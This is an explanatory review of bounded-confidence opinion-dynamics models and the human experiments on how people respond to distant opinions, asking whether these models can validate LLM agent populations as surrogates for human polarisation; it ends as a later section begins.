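# Can bounded-confidence models of opinion validate language-model agents as stand-ins for human polarisation and fragmentation?

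## The two bounded-confidence models and the case for using them as a test

Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions in a population change as its members influence one another. Researchers usually write down a rule for how one person responds to the opinions of others, then apply it repeatedly in a simulated population. The population may end up in consensus (one group of opinions), polarisation (two opposed groups) or fragmentation (more than two). Simple averaging rules tend towards consensus, so lasting disagreement is harder to explain. Bounded-confidence models explain it with the single assumption that people ignore opinions too far from their own. The distance beyond which they ignore an opinion is called the confidence threshold, written ε (epsilon).

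More recently, researchers have begun to run LLM agent populations, in which a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) plays each member. The agents start with an assigned persona or opinion, exchange messages and update their stances. If they behave as people do, they could stand in for people in studies that would otherwise be slow, costly or harmful. Opinion models offer a way to check whether they do. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, write that such models "can certify when LLM populations behave as faithful surrogates for human ones". Their claim is about classical opinion models in general, of which bounded-confidence models are the ones designed to explain separate camps.

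### Why researchers want simulated people

Classical opinion models are easy to inspect because they contain so little. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes bounded-confidence models as transparent but limited to numbers, with no representation of language. The agents in these models therefore can't make arguments or misread them. LLM agents do both, and the researcher no longer has to invent the rule by which they respond. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, describes simulations of Reddit-like and Twitter-like platforms in which researchers test moderation rules and feed algorithms, sometimes with personas built from real survey responses. It also cautions that LLMs can reproduce the average differences between social groups while reducing the variety within each group, and that they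 often exaggerate the effects found in human experiments.

In Probine and colleagues' simulation, for example, a network determines whose posts each agent can see. Each agent's prompt gives it one of five starting stances, from complete disagreement (−1) through neutrality (0) to complete agreement (+1). When an agent's turn comes, the program randomly picks a few earlier posts by its neighbours. Given its initial opinion and those posts, the agent writes a justification of its position and then a post of its own. A separate language model, trained to recognise stance, scores the post's similarity to two reference texts, one for the proposition and one against. The difference between the two scores counts as the agent's opinion at that moment. The result is a table of opinion scores over time, in the same form as the output of a mathematical model, so researchers can compare the two directly.

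Researchers have few other ways to check LLM agents. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) says that LLMs worsen a long-standing validation problem in simulation research. Researchers often judge resemblance by eye. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites echo chambers among LLM agents that "resemble classical models", and *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) objects that work on such echo chambers relies mostly on qualitative comparisons. Comparing the agents with a reference model, a mathematical model with known rules, could allow researchers to measure the resemblance.

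### The update rules

Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, have everyone update at once. In each round a person takes all the opinions no further than ε from their own, their own included, and moves to the plain average of those. If xᵢ(t) is the opinion of person i in round t, and Iᵢ(t) is the set of people j for whom |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε, then

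xᵢ(t+1) = (1/|Iᵢ(t)|) · Σ xⱼ(t), with the sum over all j in Iᵢ(t),

where |Iᵢ(t)| is the number of people in the set.

In the model of Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, people meet in random pairs instead. If the two opinions x and x′ differ by less than ε, each person moves towards the other by a fraction μ of the gap between them:

x → x + μ(x′ − x) and x′ → x′ + μ(x − x′).

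The fraction μ lies between 0 and 0.5, and at 0.5 the two opinions meet in the middle. If the gap is larger than ε, neither opinion changes. Deffuant and colleagues reason that people so far apart "do not even bother to discuss", whether from lack of understanding, conflicting interests or social pressure. *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, a companion paper by Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2001), also interprets ε as a person's uncertainty, with views outside the uncertain range having no influence on them.

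The two readings differ for LLM agents because refusing to talk limits which opinions an agent sees, whereas giving a view no weight is a way of responding to an opinion it has already seen. When the program puts a distant opinion into an agent's prompt, the agent cannot avoid the conversation, so researchers can study only its response.

Two older rules have no threshold. In DeGroot's, each person repeatedly averages their own opinion with other people's, using fixed weights. If every two people both give some weight to a common third person, the population approaches consensus. Friedkin and Johnsen add stubbornness by having a person give a fixed weight g to their starting opinion and the remaining 1 − g to the DeGroot average. Disagreement then generally lasts, unless everyone with g above 0 started with the same opinion.

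Suppose five people hold opinions 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, and update them by the Hegselmann-Krause rule with ε = 0.25. The person at 0 averages 0 and 0.2, and moves to 0.1. The person at 0.2 averages the lowest three opinions and stays at 0.2. The person at 0.4 averages 0.2 and 0.4, and moves to 0.3, because 0.8 is too far away to include. The top two average only each other's opinions and their own, and both move to 0.9. After one more round, the lower three all hold opinion 0.2. The two groups, at 0.2 and 0.9, then stay where they are in every later round.

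With ε = 0.45 the person at 0.4 and the person at 0.8 do count each other. That single link is enough to pull everyone together within four rounds:

| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
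| 4 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The consensus sits slightly below the starting average of 0.48. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) points out that the Hegselmann-Krause rule does not always preserve the average opinion, whereas Deffuant's does when everyone has the same threshold.

With ε = 0.25 and μ = 0.5, Deffuant's rule leaves these five people in three groups, whereas Hegselmann-Krause leaves them in two. Among the lowest three, the person at 0.2 first meets either the person at 0 or the person at 0.4. That pair moves to its midpoint, which is 0.3 from the third person's opinion, more than ε allows. Under DeGroot's rule with equal weights, all five reach 0.48 after one round. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's with equal weights and g = 0.5, they keep five different opinions, settling at 0.24, 0.34, 0.44, 0.64 and 0.74.

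### How many groups to expect

For larger populations whose opinions start evenly spread over the scale, Deffuant and colleagues derive a rough estimate of the number of groups. If each final group draws in everyone within ε on either side, neighbouring groups are at least 2ε apart and the outermost groups are at least ε from the ends of the scale. So n groups take up at least 2ε(n − 1) + 2ε = 2εn of a scale of length 1, and at most about 1/(2ε) of them fit. Rounded down, this gives five groups at ε = 0.1, two at 0.2 and one at 0.3. Simulations by Weisbuch and colleagues follow the rule well, with a single group above a threshold of about 0.3.

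Hegselmann and Krause started 625 simulated people at random opinions. At ε = 0.01 the run ended with 38 distinct opinions, at 0.15 with two camps and at 0.25 with consensus. When they ran each of 40 thresholds 50 times, the two camps gave way to one central group at about 0.25, and every run from 0.4 upwards ended in consensus. Lorenz, who uses a continuous density of opinions instead of individual people, puts the Hegselmann-Krause consensus threshold lower, at about 0.19, and the Deffuant threshold at about 0.27. The Deffuant figure ignores small groups that remain near the ends of the scale, which are certain to disappear only at ε = 0.5.

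These numbers assume an even spread of starting opinions and a population in which anyone can hear anyone, conditions that a simulation with LLM agents may not meet. Starnini and colleagues report that the threshold for consensus in the Hegselmann-Krause model rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 in large networks where each person has only a limited number of contacts. A few unusually open-minded members can affect the outcome as much. Weisbuch and colleagues mixed 192 people whose threshold was 0.2 with eight whose threshold was 0.4. The population first formed two camps, as the narrow-minded majority would on its own, so a run stopped early would have shown polarisation. Much later the camps merged, because the open-minded few kept pulling them towards each other.

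Sources also measure opinion on different scales. All the thresholds above are for a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing a threshold from another scale by that scale's length (the highest possible answer minus the lowest) converts it to the 0-to-1 scale. A seven-point survey question, for example, has length 6. Lorenz notes that changing the length affects the models' behaviour only by rescaling ε.

| Scale | Length | ε = 0.25 of the scale | ε = 0.45 of the scale |
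|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Five-point survey question | 4 | 1 point | 1.8 points |
| Seven-point survey question | 6 | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Survey question from 0 to 10 | 10 | 2.5 points | 4.5 points |

A coarse answer scale can hide differences between thresholds that change the outcome. On a five-point question, a person with a threshold of either 1 or 1.8 points takes account of answers one step away and ignores answers two steps away. In the worked example, one of these thresholds led to two camps and the other to consensus. The meaning of ε also varies. In some of their simulations, Hegselmann and Krause use it for the full width of the window, so a value of 0.4 there means 0.2 in each direction when the window is symmetric.

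### Ignoring an opinion and moving away from it

Each of these four rules updates an opinion by taking a weighted average, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The new opinion therefore lies between the lowest and highest of the opinions averaged, which in the Friedkin-Johnsen model include the person's own starting opinion. So no one can ever become more extreme than the most extreme person at the start. In mathematical terms, opinions stay within the convex hull of the initial ones, which on a single scale is the interval from the lowest to the highest.

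Hegselmann and Krause also prove a stronger result, which limits how wide the range can be after each round of averaging. Two people's shared weight is the sum, over every member of the population, of the smaller of the two weights they give that member. The overlap is the smallest shared weight of any pair. After one round of averaging, the range is at most (1 − overlap) times its former size. In the last round of the table, everyone averages the same five opinions, so the overlap is 1 and the range falls to zero. Once the population has split into camps at 0.2 and 0.9, members of different camps have no sources in common, so the overlap is 0 and the result does not guarantee any narrowing.

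The range property gives a simple check on LLM agents, because a population whose opinions move outside their initial range has broken all four rules. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that this happens with some families of LLMs.

One way to leave the range is repulsion, which means moving away from an opinion one has met. Repulsion is easy to confuse with ignoring, since both keep distant people apart. Starnini and colleagues describe a 2005 extension of Deffuant's model by Jager and Amblard that includes both. Two people move closer if their opinions differ by less than the confidence threshold, move apart if they differ by more than a second, larger threshold, and otherwise stay where they are. If people at 0.4 and 1.0 meet and their gap of 0.6 exceeds the second threshold, then with μ = 0.25 they move to 0.25 and 1.15. Because 1.15 is off the scale, modellers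 who use repulsion must add some way to keep opinions within it.

The difference between bounded confidence and repulsion is clearest in the influence-response function, which gives the distance and direction an opinion moves, based on its current value and the opinion it meets. In Deffuant's model, the movement is proportional to the gap between the two opinions up to ε, and zero beyond it. With repulsion, the movement becomes negative at large gaps. Averaging can hide this difference. If half the agents move towards a distant opinion and half move away by the same amount, the mean movement is zero, just as it would be if every agent had ignored that opinion.

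Ignoring distant opinions and being repelled by them also lead to different end states. Starnini and colleagues cite a proof that when repulsion begins exactly where attraction stops, a population can only reach consensus or split into two camps. Bounded confidence alone allows any number of groups.

### The argument for validation

The strongest case for treating agreement with a bounded-confidence model as validation is that people respond to one another's opinions as the model describes, and LLM agents respond to one another's in the same way, so the agents respond as people do.

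This reasoning is sound when it is stated about responses, and it gives a margin of error. Suppose that, for every combination of own opinion and opinion met, people's average movement is within 0.03 of the model's prediction and agents' average movement is within 0.05. The two averages can then differ by at most 0.08. Researchers don't have to run the human and simulated discussions side by side, because they can compare each with the same rule. This would save work, since a rule established once for people could be used to test any number of agent populations.

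To establish that people follow the model, researchers have to show participants opinions at various distances from their own and measure how far they move. Researchers have to choose those opinions, because people left to choose will mostly meet views like theirs, and their stability won't show how they respond to other views. The influence must also fall to about zero beyond some distance, since a gradual weakening would fit other models equally well. Starnini and colleagues call the data on opinion change sparse compared with the abundance of models, and they cite an ongoing dispute over whether exposure to opposing political views on social media increases or reduces polarisation.

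Testing the claim about agents requires the same measurement, with no threshold written into the code or the prompt. If the program withholds messages whose opinions are far from an agent's own, or the prompt tells agents to distrust them, the agents will follow the model whatever their own tendencies. Bounded-confidence models must also fit the data better than rival models do. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) followed discussions of a deliberately neutral topic, some among copies of one LLM and some among five different ones, including DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3. The DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen rules, which have no threshold, described the course of these discussions well. A good fit by Hegselmann-Krause to similar data would therefore not by itself show that the agents have a threshold.

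Even if both claims hold, the conclusion follows only if the two populations share parameters as well as a rule. People with a threshold of 0.15 and agents with a threshold of 0.4 would all follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule, but if opinions started evenly spread, the people would typically form two camps and the agents would agree. The conclusion also covers only what the model represents, and bounded-confidence models leave out model bias, the pull of a language model towards its own default stance on a topic regardless of its assigned opinion or what its peers say. The two populations could therefore pass the test on a topic where this pull is weak but behave differently on another.

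A study that compares only final patterns, such as the number of camps at the end of a run, instead of responses is a much weaker test, because very different rules can produce the same pattern. In the worked example, Hegselmann-Krause with ε = 0.25 left three people below the midpoint of the scale and two above it. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, in which nobody ignored anybody, produced the same split. A researcher who only counted the people on each side would have scored both as a perfect match. Consensus is even weaker evidence. Hegselmann and Krause quote a 1964 remark by Robert Abelson, an early modeller of attitudes, that universal agreement is the outcome of a very broad class of models.

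A researcher can also fit the threshold after the fact. If an agent population ends in three groups, any threshold between about 0.125 and 0.167 matches that result under the 1/(2ε) rule, and a matching threshold can be found for any other count in the same way. A match is therefore a test only if the researcher set ε beforehand from other data. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because the end state depends so much on the starting opinions, the network and the length of the run.

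Individual responses test the rule more strictly than the final pattern does. One discussion among 50 agents has a single final pattern but may contain thousands of encounters, and the model predicts no movement in any encounter between agents more than ε apart. The choice of encounters still matters. Starnini and colleagues distinguish attraction and repulsion from what they call directional updating, where a message in favour of a proposition makes any listener more favourable and a message against it makes any listener less so. Consider an agent at −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. A message at +0.5 moves it up under both attraction and directional updating. A message at −0.2 separates the two, because attraction moves the agent up towards the milder view, while directional updating moves it further down, as repulsion would. An experiment that paired only opponents would not reveal this difference,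 and neither would the log of a free discussion in which like-minded agents mostly met each other.

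## Experiments on how people respond to distant opinions

Researchers have run experiments that control which opinions each participant sees, to test whether people behave as bounded-confidence models predict. Typically a participant answers a question, sees another person's answer and then answers again. Plotting the change in the participant's answer against the original distance between the two answers gives a human influence-response function.

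### What a threshold would look like in the data

Researchers can express movement in points on the scale or as a fraction of the gap. Under Deffuant's rule, the fraction drops sharply at ε. Under a linear rule without a threshold, the fraction is the same at every distance, so the most distant opinions cause the largest movements in points. The fraction could also decline gradually, an intermediate case in which people give more distant opinions less weight but never quite ignore them.

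If people have different thresholds, averaging their responses can make sharp individual drops look like a gradual decline. Some models, such as the one in *Bounded Confidence and Cohesion-Moderated Pressure*, give each person their own threshold. Suppose five people have thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each moves half the gap towards any opinion within their threshold. At a distance of 0.2, four of them respond, so the average movement is 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4 of the gap. Suppose another five people have no thresholds, and each moves 0.5 × (1 − d) of the gap towards an opinion at distance d. The table gives the average fraction of the gap moved by these two populations and by a third in which everyone has the same threshold.

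| Distance | Everyone's threshold is 0.5 | Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 | No thresholds, fading influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last two columns are identical. Both populations move by an average of 0.08, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.08 points on the scale, in an inverted U.

The two groups can be told apart by looking at individual responses. At a distance of 0.6, two of the five people with thresholds move by 0.3 and the other three don't move, whereas all five people without thresholds move by 0.12. The share of people who don't move is therefore useful to measure. If the researcher assigns distances at random, any mixture of thresholds makes that share rise with distance, or at least not fall. However, the share could also rise without thresholds if people respond by chance, with a probability that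 declines with distance. To rule that out, a researcher would have to test the same person many times at different distances and find that they nearly always respond below some distance and almost never above it.

Wide distance bands cause a similar problem. If a researcher groups all distances from 0.4 to 0.8 together, a sharp drop at 0.6 will look like a moderate weakening.

### Factual estimates

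When a question has a correct answer, people have a reason to distrust distant opinions, since a large gap suggests that somebody has made a mistake. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, asked 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions each, such as the length of the river Oder in kilometres. After each answer, the participant saw a randomly chosen earlier participant's estimate and confidence, on a scale from 1 to 6, and could then revise their own answer. Over 885 exchanges, participants kept their estimate 53% of the time, compromised 43% and adopted the other estimate 4%. Those who compromised moved an average of 40% of the way towards the other estimate.

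Moussaïd and colleagues used these responses to draw an influence map, which shows the most common response for each combination of distance and difference in confidence. They measured distance relative to the participant's own estimate, so for someone who answered 400, an estimate of 520 was at distance 0.3. Below 0.3, most people kept their answer, and many became more confident in it. Influence was strongest between 0.3 and 1.1, where most people compromised with anyone at least as confident as themselves. Beyond 1.1, most people again kept their answer, but a majority still compromised when the other person was much more confident.

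Moussaïd and colleagues consider this consistent with bounded confidence. Influence weakened at large distances, but the map shows no distance at which it stopped regardless of how confident the other person was. They had too little data to say whether people ignore more distant answers, since 86% of the exchanges involved distances of at most 1.2 and confidence differences of at most three points. People who kept their answers may not have ignored the other estimate, since participants who started out very confident became less so in almost 70% of cases after seeing a distant estimate.

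The boundary at 1.1 also can't be converted into a share of a scale. Someone who answers 200 and sees 500 is at distance 1.5, but someone who answers 500 and sees 200 is at distance 0.6. Because the answers are positive numbers, an estimate below one's own can never be more than 1 away. The far zone therefore contains only estimates more than twice as high as the participant's own, and the experiment doesn't show how people respond to equally extreme low ones. It also doesn't test for repulsion, because the three types of response don't include moving away.

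People's responses may even depend on confidence instead of distance. Starnini and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Chacoma and Zanette in 2015, in which the difference in confidence, not the difference in opinion, determined whether people kept their own opinion, compromised or adopted the other person's. Starnini and colleagues point out that this result conflicts with bounded confidence.

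They also report a similar mix of responses in an experiment by Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016), *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*. That study, however, did not sort responses into types. It estimated how far each person moves towards the average of a group. The researchers recruited 861 people online for two games, one about the percentage of a picture that had a certain colour and the other about the number of items in a picture. In the main experiment, groups of six first answered alone and then answered twice more, each time after seeing everyone's previous answers. If x(r) is a person's answer in round r and m(r) is the group's average, the model is

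x(r+1) = x(r) + α(r) · (m(r) − x(r)).

The number α, which the researchers call influenceability, is 0 for a person who ignores the group and 1 for a person who adopts its average. Most people's values lay between 0 and 0.5. Using one pair of values for the whole population, the model predicted final answers with less error than assuming that nobody changes their answer. The error was 31% lower in the colour game and 18% lower in the counting game. A few people had negative values, but Vande Kerckhove and colleagues suggest that this was because they started close to the average, where almost any change is a move away from it.

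This model has no threshold. A supplement to the 2015 version of *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour* tests whether movement is proportional to the distance from the group average or follows a curve. The test did not reject proportionality (p = 0.5). This is weaker evidence against bounded confidence than it seems, because the group average can hide a threshold. Suppose a person answers 40 and the others answer 42, 44, 46, 48 and 90. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule with a threshold of 10 points, or 0.1 of the scale, this person ignores the 90 and moves to 44, the average of the remaining five answers. The average of all six is 51.7, so the linear model records a move of about a third of the way towards the group average (α = 0.34).

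The disagreements were also small. In the colour game, with answers from 0 to 100, half of the first answers were within 5.5 points of the group's average, or 0.055 of the scale. This is far below the thresholds of 0.2 to 0.3 at which bounded-confidence models typically go from two camps to consensus. People also revised their answers inconsistently. In a control experiment, 207 of the participants unknowingly saw some pictures twice, with the other answers shifted to stay exactly as far from the participant's own. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues estimate from this that a person's revised answer in the colour game varies by about 5.4 points for reasons that no model of influence could predict. With that much noise, a researcher would need many trials per person to find individual thresholds.

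The experiment offers another explanation for lasting disagreement. The median distance from the group average fell by 24% after people first saw the others' answers, but by only 16% after the second time. If each later reduction were again two-thirds of the one before, people would settle on their answers with about 46% of the original distance remaining. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues note that groups might therefore never reach consensus even though influence is linear.

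Adams, White and Araujo (2022), in *Person-to-person opinion dynamics*, controlled the reliability of the other opinion as well as its distance. They argue that ε is too abstract and subjective for an experimenter to control, whereas reliability can be set and explained to participants. In their online game, 257 players searched for a hidden dot in 3,760 games. A blue circle stood for the player's own opinion and was always reliable. A red circle stood for another person's opinion and was reliable with a stated probability p of 20%, 50% or 80%; otherwise the program drew it at random. The player then drew a circle of their own.

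The researchers compared the results with a model by Martins, in which people use Bayes' rule to judge whether the other opinion is informative. After seeing an opinion at distance d, they believe it is informative with probability

p* = p · φ(d) / (p · φ(d) + 1 − p),

where φ(d) is the height of a bell curve at that distance. If both sides have equally precise information, they then move p* · d/2. Since φ(d) shrinks quickly as d grows, the model predicts that people ignore very distant opinions even at high reliability. It is in effect a bounded-confidence model with a soft edge.

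Distance did not stop the players from being influenced, and reliability had a large effect on how far they moved. When the circles hardly overlapped or were apart, players moved on average 44% of the way towards a red circle with 80% reliability, 22% of the way at 50% and 13% at 20%. Players also differed in their choices. At 20% reliability the median movement was 2% of the distance, so most players stayed with the blue circle and a minority moved much further. Adams and colleagues interpret the results as a choice between keeping one's own position, compromising and adopting the other position.

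Players sometimes moved away, but mostly from nearby circles. At 20% reliability, they moved more than 50 pixels away in 31 of 299 games with clearly overlapping circles (10%), compared with 14 of 824 games with distant ones (2%). At 80% reliability, nobody moved that far from a distant circle. Models of repulsion predict the opposite. Adams and colleagues suspect that players took an unreliable circle near their own as evidence against that area. That inference would make sense in a search for a dot but has no obvious counterpart in a political discussion. They also acknowledge that players may not have fully treated the blue circle as their own opinion.

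### Social and political attitudes

Questions without a correct answer are closer to the disagreements that bounded-confidence models are meant to explain. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two laboratory studies at the University of Groningen that used such questions, with answers on a scale from 0 to 100, mainly to look for repulsion. In Study 1, 89 sociology students saw one other person's opinion at a time, in 617 exchanges. In Study 2, 100 students from all faculties interacted in real time, in 850 exchanges. In about half of these exchanges, the researchers tried to make participants dislike their partner, for example by revealing that the partner had acted selfishly in a game or chosen to send a stigmatising message.

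One hypothesis was that movement towards the other person would first grow with distance and then shrink, as it does on average in a population where people have different thresholds. In Study 1, movement kept growing roughly linearly with distance. In Study 2, the curve was less regular, but movement stayed above zero at large distances. The table gives the average movement calculated from each study's published regression coefficients, with Deffuant's rule for comparison (ε = 0.25, μ = 0.2).

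| Distance in points | Study 1 | Study 2, no manipulation | Study 2, disliked partner | Deffuant's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 40 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 60 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 80 | 17.1 | 15.7 | 14.1 | 0 |

The steep rise from 60 to 80 in the third column is uncertain, because it depends on a regression term that narrowly missed statistical significance. But none of the curves falls to zero at large distances. If the curves are right, LLM agents that followed Deffuant's rule perfectly would not reproduce how these students responded to distant opinions.

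Random variation in the first answers may explain part of the upward slope. Suppose a student whose settled view is 50 answers 60 the first time and 50 the second. If the other person's opinion is 10, the student starts 50 points away and appears to move 10 points closer. If it is 90, the student starts 30 points away and appears to move 10 points further away. Large distances will therefore coincide with apparent attraction even if nobody influences anybody. Neither study included people who answered twice without seeing another opinion, so the size of this effect is unknown. Random variation could hide weak repulsion as well as exaggerate attraction.

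The share of people who didn't move is less prone to this problem, and Takács and colleagues use it to test bounded confidence directly. In Study 2, participants kept exactly the same opinion in 75.2% of exchanges in the quarter with the smallest distances, where a fraction of the gap may be too small to report. The share was 50.5% in the next quarter and 50.8% in the most distant half. If people had different thresholds, the share would have risen between these two groups, unless hardly anyone's threshold lay in that range. People could still have moved much less often at the very largest distances without this showing, because the last figure covers half of all exchanges.

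The two studies found no repulsion from distant opinions. In Study 2, participants moved away from their partner's opinion in 7.4% of exchanges without the manipulation and 8.7% with it, a difference well within chance. In Study 1, participants moved away mainly when their opinion was already very close to their partner's, which left little room to move closer. But the manipulation was too weak to make participants dislike their partners on average. It lowered the average rating of the partner from 60 to 57 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Participants were also anonymous students who could assume that their partners were students too, and repulsion might need a visible difference between groups. Starnini and colleagues cite a 2024 follow-up by Keijzer and colleagues, which found weak evidence of repulsion only when strong disagreement and ideological difference coincided.

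Balietti, Getoor and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing opinion polarization*, gave participants arguments to read on a divisive political issue, whether the US government should redistribute wealth. They first collected 158 essays from people with a wide range of views. About six months later, they matched new participants with these writers, varying both their agreement on redistribution and their similarity in other respects, such as hobbies and home town. Each participant saw a profile of what they had in common with the writer, then read the essay. The analysis covers 1,068 participants, with opinions on a scale from −27 to +27.

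Readers tended to move towards the writer however far apart they started. The gap between them shrank most when it had been between 15 and 20 points, or 0.28 to 0.37 of the scale. Balietti and colleagues attribute this pattern to a combination of how strongly readers held their views, which also differed with distance, and whether reader and writer were on the same side. The smaller reductions at greater distances are therefore not clear evidence that influence weakens with distance. Even readers with strong views became more moderate after reading an opponent's essay, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold that separates the two sides.

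Starnini and colleagues, however, cite this experiment as support for the principle of bounded confidence, because feeling close to the writer was associated with an 86% increase in the probability that a reader would move towards them. But this closeness is a feeling about a person, while ε is a distance between opinions. A reader could feel close to an opponent who supported the same football team. Reading an opposing essay did make people feel much less close to its writer, so the two are related, but the researchers did not assign the feeling at random. Something else, such as a generally trusting character, could have made some readers both feel closer and move further. The result shows that sympathy is associated with influence, but not whether influence stops at any distance between opinions.

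Exposure to the other side doesn't always bring people closer. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, paid Democrats and Republicans to follow automated accounts that shared messages from politicians and opinion leaders on the other side. According to Starnini and colleagues' summary, this could make conservatives more extreme. That would be a move away from the other side, which bounded-confidence models cannot produce. Balietti and colleagues suggest that people resist messages from professionals more than those from ordinary people like themselves. Moving away doesn't seem typical, since *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found few such boomerang effects. These two experiments do not establish how the reaction depends on the distance between opinions. Someone who follows a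 party's politicians for weeks sees opinions at many distances, along with strong signals about which group they come from.

The attitude experiments therefore give bounded confidence less support than the factual ones. Moussaïd and colleagues found some discounting of distant estimates, but on factual questions where discounting is a sensible way to avoid errors. In the most direct test on attitudes, students were as likely to respond to a distant opinion as to a moderately distant one. None of these experiments provides a human value of ε, the confidence bound, that researchers could compare with a value for LLM agents.

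The conclusion applies only to opinions that people have already encountered. Outside the laboratory, people can avoid distant opinions, so bounded confidence could describe poorly how people respond to those opinions but still describe reasonably well whom they talk to. This only partly supports using bounded-confidence models to validate LLM agents, because agents in most simulations cannot choose whom they talk to.

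### Polarisation from the exchange of arguments

If distant opinions still attract people, modellers need another explanation for polarisation. Banisch and Shamon (2022) develop one, argument communication theory, in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*. In this theory, an opinion is the balance of the arguments a person holds for and against something. People pass single arguments to each other, and a person's opinion changes when they accept a new one.

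In this theory, two people who already agree can make each other more extreme, which no averaging rule allows. For example, two people each hold two arguments for a wind farm and one against, so both have an opinion of +1. They share the argument against but have different arguments in favour. If each tells the other one new argument in favour, both end up at +2. In the original version of the theory, which Mäs and Flache published in 2013, people prefer to talk to those with similar opinions. Supporters then mostly hear new arguments in favour and opponents mostly hear new arguments against, so the two sides move apart without repulsion.

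Banisch and Shamon add biased processing, the tendency to accept arguments more readily if they fit one's current opinion. Suppose a supporter accepts 70% of new arguments in favour and 30% of those against, and an opponent does the reverse. If both hear one new argument of each kind, the supporter moves by +0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 on average, and the opponent by −0.4. Their opinions move apart after hearing balanced information, even though each accepts some arguments from the other side.

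This bias can also look like a threshold. The supporter will usually respond less to an opponent's arguments than to an ally's, and opponents' opinions are on average further from the supporter's own. A researcher who plotted average movement against distance could see influence decline with distance and conclude that people have limited confidence in distant opinions, when they are judging each argument by its fit with what they already think.

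The evidence for biased processing comes from a survey experiment in which people read arguments about six technologies for producing electricity. Banisch and Shamon report that a model with this bias explained the resulting changes of opinion better than earlier models, and that similar strengths of bias also reproduced the spread of opinions in the survey. The experiment supports biased processing but does not rule out that some people also have thresholds.

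Experiments that show participants only a number cannot detect this process, and they may underestimate how open people are. In the second study by Takács and colleagues, about 58% of participants' opinions stayed the same after they saw their partner's position. After the partners also exchanged persuasive messages, the share fell to about 37%. LLM agents normally exchange messages that contain reasons, so human responses to bare numbers are an incomplete standard for judging them.

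Balietti and colleagues' results partly fit argument communication theory, because readers with strong views became more extreme after reading an essay from their own side. Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment by Mäs and Flache in which some participants exchanged only opinions, some only arguments and some both. The results showed that the exchange of arguments can explain polarisation without repulsion. Bounded confidence and argument communication theory differ most clearly for people who hold the same opinion for different reasons. Bounded confidence predicts that these people will keep the same opinion when they talk, while argument communication theory predicts that they will become more extreme.

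## Agents compared with Hegselmann-Krause when the threshold is written into the code

The experiments on people supply no value of ε for LLM agents to match, but researchers can choose a value themselves and check whether agents carry out the resulting model. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) did this with agents that ran on Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 models and posted short messages about free markets and planned economies. It used Hegselmann-Krause to define what the agents' instructions were supposed to make them do, and tested whether they did it rather than whether they behaved like people.

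### From numbers to text and back

The Hegselmann-Krause rule works on numbers, whereas agents read and write text, so each update needs a translation in both directions. The program turns the reference model's opinions for the current round, which range from −1 to 1 with 0 as neutral, into posts. An agent reads its neighbours' posts and writes a new one. The program converts this post back into a number and compares it with the Hegselmann-Krause opinion for the same agent and round. The next round starts from the reference model's opinions, whatever the agents wrote.

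Because of this restart, errors don't carry over to later rounds or reach other agents. In a free discussion they would add up. If an agent lands on the wrong side of neutral in 9% of updates, and its errors are independent, it has a 39% chance of getting through ten rounds without one. Its neighbours would also read the mistaken posts and respond to them. The experiment therefore tests single updates and can't show whether a population of these agents would reach consensus or split into camps.

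Even in a single update, a post may express an opinion too strongly, the agent may combine the posts badly, or the result may be converted back into the wrong number. The comparison gives one combined error for all three steps.

Ju and colleagues call consistency with the reference model necessary but not sufficient for a meaningful simulation. If agents can't average a few opinions when told to, a researcher has no grounds for trusting them with a more complicated instruction. But researchers want to use LLM agents to simulate discussions that no simple formula describes, where they have no correct answers to check the agents against. An agent could average opinions about the economy perfectly and still respond unrealistically to an insult or a personal story. Consistency also doesn't show that people follow the reference model, and the experiments on attitudes give reason to doubt that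 they do.

### Small changes of wording

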